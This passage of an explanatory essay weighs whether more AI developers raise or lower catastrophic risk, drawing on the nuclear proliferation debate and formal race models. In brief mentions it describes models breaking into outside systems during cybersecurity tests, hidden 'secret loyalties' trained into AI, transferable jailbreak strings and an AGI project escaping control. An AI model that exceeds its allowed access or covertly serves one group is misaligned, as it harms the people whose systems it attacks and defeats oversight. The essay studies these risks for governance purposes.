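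Hindsight can distort judgements of the risk in either direction. Once people know that one switch prevented an explosion at Goldsboro, they can easily imagine the switch failing without asking how likely that was. Others take the harmless outcome as proof that the safeguards were good enough. In the 1970s, Sandia's specialists could not show how unsafe some American weapons might be in a fire or crash. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that further study and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred.

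A further bias affects only the worst outcomes. If a nuclear war killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone able to count such wars will find none, whether the risk has been tiny or large. The 77 quiet years are still some evidence about the risk of less deadly events, such as an explosion in North Carolina or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because billions of people would have survived them. Even a full war between the superpowers would probably have left some survivors, though far fewer people to study it.

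### Does Sagan need to be right only once?

Krepon's remark in Arms Control Wonk that Sagan has to be right only once correctly describes how a constant annual risk accumulates. At the median estimate of 0.9 per cent a year, the chance of an inadvertent war within a century would be about 60 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 per cent to more than 99 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of a century without nuclear use would require an annual risk of about 0.05 per cent. Showing from the record alone that the risk is that low would take more than 5,800 years without nuclear use.

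A single nuclear use would refute the view that deterrence and careful management can never fail. If it began with an organisational mistake, it would also support the view that such mistakes cause these failures. But one use in 78 years would imply an annual rate of about 1.3 per cent, which is well within the range already consistent with the years without nuclear use.

Krepon's remark also leaves out the wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented. Suppose that a new arsenal halves the annual chance of a conventional war that would kill a million people, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This saves an average of 5,000 lives a year. Suppose the arsenal also adds a 0.1 per cent annual chance of nuclear use. If that use would kill two million people, the average loss is 2,000 lives a year, which is less than the arsenal saves and so favours Waltz. If it would set off a war that killed 100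 million, the average loss is 100,000 lives a year, which favours Sagan. A single failure is therefore enough to prove Sagan right only if it kills more people than deterrence has saved.

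## Why might many AI developers be safer than a few?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they believed that many AI systems would be safer than a few. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account of a dinner at which they asked whether a few systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones would be safer. They chose many because competing systems could keep one another in check, much as people act together against criminals. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI.

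The blogger Scott Alexander quoted more of that interview in a critical reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). Levy had asked whether giving the technology away would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would together stop the occasional bad actor. He added that if one AI were vastly more powerful than the rest, nothing could counteract it if it failed or a bad actor took it over.

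Musk gave a narrower reason in April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against Altman. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he said that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance". That is a good reason to want a second developer, but a tenth might add much less counterbalance than the second did.

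Alexander objected that openness lets the most careless person decide how soon an AI is run. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes his work before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can run it at once. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar point in a 2016 email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. If AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help unscrupulous people with enough hardware. Sutskever thought OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and the company went on to do so.

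### What Altman and Musk have said since

Altman still warns against concentrating AI, but he now also asks for public control. In February 2026 he said that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin" and that the world urgently needed to regulate it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*, 2026). Two months later, in *Our principles* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI wanted to put general AI in as many hands as possible. He added that OpenAI might sometimes have to give people less freedom for resilience, and that developers and governments might need to solve serious safety problems together before going further.

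The Decoder points out that Altman offers wide access to AI rather than competing providers. A billion people using one company's models do not balance its power, because the company can change the models or cut off their access.

Fortune (2023) reported Musk's view that a "unipolar" future, with one company monopolising AI, would be undesirable. But in a July 2026 interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that founding OpenAI had sped up AI development, which he had not intended. OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google but became another competitor in the race, and former OpenAI staff went on to found Anthropic, which Musk considered the leader by the time of the interview. Musk competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but he is describing a drawback of his own decision.

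### A check on any one power

One political argument for having many developers is that they prevent any one company or government from gaining unchecked power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes this argument in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a balance of power the foundation of safety.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how a single project could escape control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve one person or group. Without competitors, the project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, which would then be less able to act as an independent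 check. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

This resembles Waltz's premise that a state with its own deterrent does not have to submit to a stronger one. The premise holds among AI developers only if the others stay close enough to the leader to prevent it from gaining a permanent lead. LeCun expects them to, because he thinks breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the cost of computing power naturally concentrates economic power, but he told Fortune (2026) that this was very different from saying only one or a few companies would exist.

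Alexander replied in 2015 that governments already restrain powerful companies. A company could escape that restraint only if its AI became strong enough to defeat a government before the government could respond. But if AI can advance that fast, rival systems would have little time to balance it either. This is a good answer to the fear of a corporate takeover, but it does not cover a president or general who takes control of the only advanced AI project, since the danger then comes from the government itself. Having several companies with advanced AI would make such a coup harder, unless the same government could command them all.

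Waltz's theory supports this argument less than it seems to, because AI companies competing closely at the frontier look more like the several equal powers he distrusted than like small states with modest deterrents. The companies also have nothing to retaliate with, so they depend on courts, customers and governments for much of the balancing.

### AI systems that counter one another

LeCun's version of the argument depends less on politics. As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs it from a podcast interview, a hostile AI that tries to manipulate someone will first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He adds that throughout history people have found countermeasures to new technologies, in a long back-and-forth.

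The premise in the nuclear debate closest to LeCun's argument is that arming a second state cancels the first one's advantage. The second state's weapons do this by deterring attacks, whereas LeCun's filter has to block them. It must stop nearly every attack, and an attacker who fails can usually try again.

For the filter to work, ordinary people need assistants that are about as capable as the systems used against them and that act in their interests. It also helps if the assistant and the attacking system come from different developers. If one company supplied everyone's assistant, a fault in its models might make the assistants harmful or unable to detect the same fault in an attacking system.

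Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, rejects the comparison with ordinary computer security because people can recover from a hacked account, but there may be no second chance after an AI catastrophe. Software filters also can't stop every attack. Altman gives the example of a new pathogen, which he thinks would require defences across society.

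Alexander gives a partial answer in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, the closed models could help people prepare during those six months. He also expects misuse to worsen gradually. AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and the first deaths would lead governments to act. But he admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

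He has also softened his 2015 objection. He had assumed that advanced AI would be an algorithm that could leak, so that anyone who had it could become a frontier developer. Today people who download a model can use it, but they cannot advance the frontier without huge computing power. Yet his new argument depends on careful developers being ahead. If many developers reached the frontier together, defenders would have less time to prepare, so the argument supports wide access to slightly older models better than it supports having more developers at the frontier.

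### Does defence keep pace with attack?

Software security offers the best evidence so far, because attackers and defenders both use AI there. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, much the same share as before, so the number exploited roughly doubled.

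Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, so a rich company can keep up, at least for a time. Many other programs depend on a few volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that about 4 per cent of the flaws on Anthropic's public list of those found by its AI had been fixed. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The true share could be higher, because some reports may be recent and some maintainers may fix a flaw without updating the list.

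A spam filter blocks a message as it arrives, but a software flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Having more AI developers would not by itself add people to write and install fixes, though better AI could do more of that work.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include OpenAI, Google and Meta, argues that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. The figures support this, but they also suggest that defenders need the models first. A developer can give them this lead by holding back a public release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding flaws. The more developers reach that level, the more likely one of them will release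 such a model before defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. But a single developer would decide which defenders got help, and could leave out small organisations or foreign countries.

### Different methods, different mistakes

The open letter also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If every important system came from one developer, a mistake in that developer's safety method would affect them all. Several developers might try different methods, so if one method failed, others could still have a sound system. This resembles Waltz's advice to scatter missiles so that no single attack can destroy them all.

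The argument requires the methods to be really different and the world to survive the failure of one of them. Suppose each method independently has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. With three developers, the chance that all three methods are flawed is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is flawed is about 27 per cent. Diversity therefore helps greatly in finding one method that works, but it does not help if any single failure would be fatal.

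Different companies can also make the same mistakes. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Open-weight models can even reduce diversity, because thousands of organisations that build on one model may inherit the same flaw. As the letter argues, outsiders can examine an open model and find faults its developer missed. But the letter also concedes that a developer loses control of the weights after releasing them, so finding a fault does not remove it from the copies already in use.

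One large project could get some of the same benefit by funding several teams to try different methods, but its managers could shut down a team whose results were inconvenient. An independent company can carry on when a rival thinks it is wrong, which is the best reason to expect separate developers to try a wider range of methods.

### Competition on safety

Customers and regulators can compare developers only if there are several. Forethought suggests that companies may examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if buyers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Economists and campaigners call this kind of competition a race to the top. Careless companies would lose business, much as Waltz expected badly run states to fail.

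In July 2026, Musk proposed a more direct form of comparison, in which leading companies would let rivals review a new model for a week or two before its release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had found. He thought this would let competitors "keep each other honest". The proposal would go further than current practice. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, share information about threats but do not share unreleased models, and that Musk's xAI is not a member.

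Rival developers have the skill to review a model, but they have reasons to exaggerate its faults and delay its release, or to overlook its faults and expect the same in return. Several reviewers would make either kind of dishonesty harder to hide. A regulator could also use their findings without letting them decide whether to release the model.

But customers mostly punish failures that they notice and suffer from. A bank will stop using a model that leaks its data, but it has less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mainly harm other people. Sagan's reply to Waltz applies here too, since a careless company may harm others as it fails. Competition on safety can work well for frequent, small failures, but it works for a critical attempt only if smaller failures reveal beforehand which developers are careless.

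A handful of developers may be best for regulators, who would have nothing to compare a single developer with. But Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that the cost of huge data centres has kept the number of frontier developers low, which makes regulators' work easier. He warns that smaller and cheaper models could spread dangerous capabilities to developers that regulators cannot see. Rules for the largest companies need not drive out smaller ones. Amodei says many of the rules Anthropic has supported apply only to cutting-edge models or exempt companies with low revenue or training costs.

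The evidence from 2026 is that competition still pushes companies towards speed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow down on their own, and want governments, rivals or other outside bodies to impose restraint. If buyers rewarded caution strongly enough, a company could slow down on its own.

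### One project or several?

A developer with a secure lead can spend months testing a system without fearing that a less careful rival will take the lead. This is the best argument for having fewer developers, and it has led some people to propose combining Western AI development in a single project. Forethought considered what such a project would change.

| | Reasons for one project | Reasons for several |
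|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | They would no longer compete with each other | Regulation could slow the race, and competition can reward safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause | China might pool its own efforts, and bureaucracy could slow the American project |
| Theft of models | There would be fewer systems to protect, with more government help | A single project would be a more tempting target and might face attacks sooner |
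| Concentration of power | The project's founders could write in checks and sales through competing companies | The project could abandon those checks once it was powerful |

Forethought argues that speeding up early in a race with China could let the United States go more slowly later, when the systems become dangerous. But the United States would still have to choose to use its lead to slow down. If politicians created the project to beat China, they might find it hard to explain a pause just before the finish.

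Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that one project would be better. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, because of the danger from concentrated power. This assumes that governments could restrain several competing companies fairly well. Someone who doubts this, and who fears losing control of AI more than a coup, could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project. Another possibility is an international project, since several governments would share control of it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one.

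The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Alexander observes that it mostly failed to press its advantage. This is mild evidence that whoever is ahead can hold back, though that restraint depended on political leaders rejecting the preventive war that some officers wanted.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of frontier AI companies with the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A chief executive who releases a model also makes a decision that could affect millions, although any harm would come later, when people misuse the model, rather than within half an hour, as in a nuclear launch. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, that members of Congress have tried to limit it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree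 to a launch.

Adding developers would not solve this problem, because each new chief executive could also release a model alone. Having more developers would make it harder for any one of them to dominate the others, but it would also give more people the power to make an irreversible mistake. Requiring several people to approve the release of a developer's most dangerous models, or letting an outside body block the release, would make such a mistake less likely without creating a monopoly.

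## How does the number of AI developers change the total risk?

Each extra developer is one more organisation that could make an irreversible mistake. Let *h* be the per-developer risk, meaning the chance that one developer causes a catastrophe in a given period, such as a year. A first estimate of the total risk assumes that *N* developers have the same *h* and fail independently. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is then (1 − *h*)ᴺ, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ.

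If each developer's risk, *h*, is 1 per cent a year, the total annual risk is 3.0 per cent with three developers and 9.6 per cent with ten. Over ten years, the total is 26 per cent with three and 63 per cent with ten. Each of the ten developers would have to reduce its annual risk to about 0.3 per cent for the group to be no more dangerous than three. Adding developers reduces the total risk only if the risk from each falls faster than roughly 1/*N*. Adding a second developer, for instance, would have to cut the risk from each by about half.

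Developers are unlikely to be equally careful, and one careless company can add more risk than several careful ones combined. Three developers that each have a risk of 0.5 per cent have a total risk of 1.5 per cent. A fourth with a risk of 5 per cent would raise the total to 6.4 per cent.

The formula uses the number of organisations, but each critical attempt is a separate chance to fail. If ten companies merged into one that made ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent risk, the total risk would still be 9.6 per cent. A merger reduces the risk only if the new company makes fewer attempts or takes more care over each.

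Other dangers, such as nuclear war, grow with the number of pairs of actors, which is *N*(*N* − 1)/2. When the number of nuclear states rises from two to nine, the number that could have an accident grows by a factor of 4.5, while the number of pairs grows from one to 36, though most of those pairs have no quarrel.

Among AI developers, loss of control resembles a nuclear accident, because one developer can cause it alone. Sabotage between rivals is more like a nuclear war, which takes two sides, so its risk depends on the number of pairs of developers. Three developers form three pairs and ten form 45. If each pair had a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic clash, the total risk from clashes would be 0.3 per cent with three developers and 4.4 per cent with ten.

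### When failures are linked

Independence is a strong assumption for companies that use similar methods. In every row of this table, each developer considered alone has a risk of about 1 per cent.

| How the failures are related | Total risk, three developers | Total risk, ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| A 10% chance that everyone's method has the same flaw, and then a separate 10% chance that each developer triggers it | 2.7% | 6.5% |
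| Half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that strikes all of them together | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| All fail together or not at all | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If failures are perfectly correlated, extra developers add nothing to the total risk. But developers can share a flaw without all failing together. In the second row, either every developer's systems have the flaw or none do, and if they do, each new developer adds another chance that someone triggers it. The tenth developer therefore adds about 0.4 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 0.9 if failures are independent.

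Correlated failures raise the risk of catastrophe when safety depends on some AI systems continuing to work. Suppose three developers each have one system with a 1 per cent chance of failing, and working systems could contain one that had failed, so that a catastrophe would require all three to fail. The chance of catastrophe would be one in a million if the failures were independent, but 1 per cent if they were perfectly correlated.

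Nobody has measured how strongly catastrophic failures are correlated, because none have happened, but indirect evidence suggests that developers share weaknesses. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that a single approach, deep learning, has dominated the field for at least a decade. They also cite a 2023 paper in which Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models often worked on other companies' models too, though much better on some than on others. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins during tests, which also suggest shared weaknesses.

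This evidence fits the second row of the table better than the last. The companies' models had similar faults, but these did not all appear at the same time or to the same degree. We cannot tell from a few security incidents how far the same would be true of a loss of control, so any figure for the correlation is a guess.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

The arithmetic so far treats *h* as fixed, but having more rivals may change how careful each developer is. Most later work on this question starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

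The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

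Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the capability gap between the top two. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, the chance that its AI works, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

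So the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is, and the number of teams matters only through that gap. When *n* capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, they divide the range into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The average gap between the top two teams is therefore μ/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as teams join. If μ is less than *e*, the leader's average safety is μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), and the average risk of disaster is

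1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive by integrating over all possible gaps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula. For larger values of μ, the formula has an extra term because safety cannot exceed its maximum, even when the leader's gap is very large. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three, 83 per cent with five and 91 per cent with ten. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

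In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Extra teams raise the risk because a close rival makes the winner less careful, not because there are more attempts that could each cause a disaster, as in 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ.

### When extra teams make the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 0.5. A higher μ means winning depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

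| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams can reduce the total risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks to compensate for their weakness, while strong teams can be careful. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. If capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra pressure to cut corners. In one case, going from two teams to five more than halves the risk.

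When teams know everyone's capability, extra teams always increase the danger. The paper states that the same is true when teams know nobody's capability, but its formula gives a slightly weaker result, in which the risk stays at zero until the number of teams exceeds μ/*e* and then rises.

AI companies today are somewhere between the last two rows. Public tests show roughly where each company stands, but companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. If that leaves them unsure of their rivals' progress, and if skill counts for much more than haste, another competitor could reduce the risk that the winner takes. Anyone who uses this result to argue for more developers would have to show that both conditions hold. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can slow down in return for a rival's restraint.

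The number of teams matters less in a different kind of model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that copy the most successful strategies. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some copy their opponent's last move. Ignoring the rules makes a developer faster but risks a setback.

In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, where cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, unsafe development spreads unless the chance of a setback is above about 78 per cent. When that chance is above 33 per cent, the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, so between the two figures competition leaves them all worse off. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe strategies do much better. Han and colleagues report that going from two teams to several mainly changes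 the upper threshold. In their model, the expected wait for the prize matters more than the number of developers.

### Splitting the same resources among more companies

Three models from 2026 are closer to today's industry. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not the political scientist who modelled nuclear proliferation in 1982.) Speed raises a company's chance of building AGI first, while safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

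If more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, with a higher risk of catastrophe once it arrives. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because staying out would not protect a company from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

The critical number also determines whether giving each company more resources raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. The effect below that number is the opposite of the effect above it, although more resources always bring AGI forward. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. According to the same article, a company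 can gain from a believable promise to go slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too.

Results for a fixed pool of resources apply more directly to breaking up a large company or stopping a merger than to letting in a new developer that brings its own money and computers. Such a developer adds to the industry's resources as well as dividing the market.

### Adding labs that bring their own computers

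Gan (2026) models the second case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each new lab arrives with as much computing power as the others. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

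A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but finishing first does not guarantee it. In the main version, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning it over a rival by 2.5.

| Number of labs and how they behave | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
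| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

For three racing labs, Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 per cent share. The model produces the other figures. When Gan instead assumed 25 per cent for three racing labs, a common rule reduced that figure to 3.8 per cent. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than their size.

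Labs speed up as their number grows because each becomes less willing to delay. Another month of delay gives safety research more time and so reduces the accumulated hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. With two labs, each accepts the month only if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.050. This threshold rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four. An industry that followed one rule would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. A racing lab demands more because it counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. It can also take the prize from rivals by moving faster, and each new lab adds a rival.

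These results depend on how Gan counts the hazard. In the main version, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each lab's hazard falls as 1/*N*. That cancels the effect of adding more independent chances to fail, so the whole increase from 53 to 81 per cent comes from labs going faster.

Gan also tried giving every lab a fixed hazard at a given speed. The reduction a lab demands is then about 0.075 with two labs, 0.083 with three, 0.080 with four and 0.075 with five, so labs can become slightly less hasty once there are more than three. The total risk still rose with every lab from the first to the fifth, because the hazard from each lab fell only a little, more slowly than 1/*N*.

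One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule for all three. If one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut the share they spend on capability only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as the one the rule would bring. In the model, labs cannot change their pace during the race, so they cannot reward or punish one another.

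### Two companies that can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than the companies' full speed of 1. When the leading company's capability is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

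The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race beyond the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a steady pace at the threshold, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these boundaries, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, both are equilibria. Inside that range, both companies would generally prefer to pace, but a company that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.

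In the older model, knowing more about rivals usually increased the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that such knowledge helps, because pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models for a time before releasing them. The results differ because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. A company that quickly discovers its rival has broken away can start racing too, and this prospect discourages the rival from trying. In a contest where each side chooses only once, knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure.

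The model has only two companies, so it cannot show what a third would do. The hazard depends only on the leader's capability, so a third company some way behind would not directly add to it. But the other two would have to watch that company and trust its restraint.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, a participant chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid at least 2.4 times as much, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

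The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, while a single round earned at most 2.4 points. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the fraction of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

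Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's two preregistered predictions held. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the rate was 56 per cent in both groups. They also expected participants' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. A group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation from each of the other groups.

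The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern was imitation. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

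The evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in the full regression, which accounted for first-round choices, and not significant (*p* = 0.11) in the regression that left them out. But among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

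Every participant had exactly one opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether five rivals would provoke more risk-taking than one, or whether one provokes more than none. The setback also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt rivals too. The imitation result is somewhat relevant to the number of developers, because each additional developer is another company whose corner-cutting the others might copy.

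### If the winner does not take all

Most of these results depend on a large reward for coming first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity measures how much a team loses when a rival succeeds, and lowering it makes the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable. Tan's *The Suicide Region* treats the contest between the United States and China as a preemption game, in which a side gains by moving first. In the experiment, the prize was worth several times a participant's expected earnings from all the rounds combined.

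In Gan's model, catastrophe becomes more likely the more a head start matters. With three labs, the chance is 81 per cent if a head start counts for twice as much as in the main version, 49 per cent if it counts for half as much, and 12 per cent if it does not affect the prize at all. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no prize for finishing first, only profits that rise with a company's capability. Companies still race when the danger is low, so a race does not require a single winner, but nobody has extended that result to larger numbers of companies.

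Sharing the prize should therefore make a race safer. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which every company promises to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. In the model, this has the same effect as reducing enmity. If three teams know one another's capabilities, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 75 per cent. If they promise half the prize, and consider such a donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk falls to 61 per cent. The promise works only if a company powerful enough to break it still keeps it.

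More surprisingly, Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This doesn't refute Scott Alexander's objection that openness lets the most careless person decide when to run an AI, because every lab in the model spends the same share on safety, so none is more careless than the others. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who could read the findings, and real companies publish late and keep some of their work private.

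It is uncertain how long a lead in AI would last. Rendall and colleagues describe some writers who think the first state or group to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and others who think espionage would soon erase any advantage. So far leads have been short, with the best open-weight models only months behind the closed ones. That may change if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, because a lead of a few months would then matter much more.

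Whether the first developer to succeed can stop the others affects which danger from having many developers is greater. If it can, the others never make their own critical attempts, and the total risk is the winner's risk alone. Extra developers then matter mostly because they make the winner hurry. If leads are short, developers have less reason to hurry, but more of them reach the dangerous level and make their own attempts, so the total risk comes closer to 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ. Adding the full danger of a winner-takes-all race to the full danger of many separate attempts would overstate the risk. The two dangers can still combine, though, if companies race because they *believe* the winner will take all and then discover that it doesn't.

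## Do AI companies have the conditions that produce organisational accidents?

The formulas for total risk take the per-developer risk, *h*, as given or make it depend on competition. Sagan's work on military organisations suggests that *h* also depends on the developer's systems, because even careful people can have accidents if their systems are complex, tightly coupled and hard to protect with back-ups. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether this applied to AI companies. That summer, several organisations disclosed that AI agents (models that work through long tasks without a person directing each step) had attacked real computer systems during tests.

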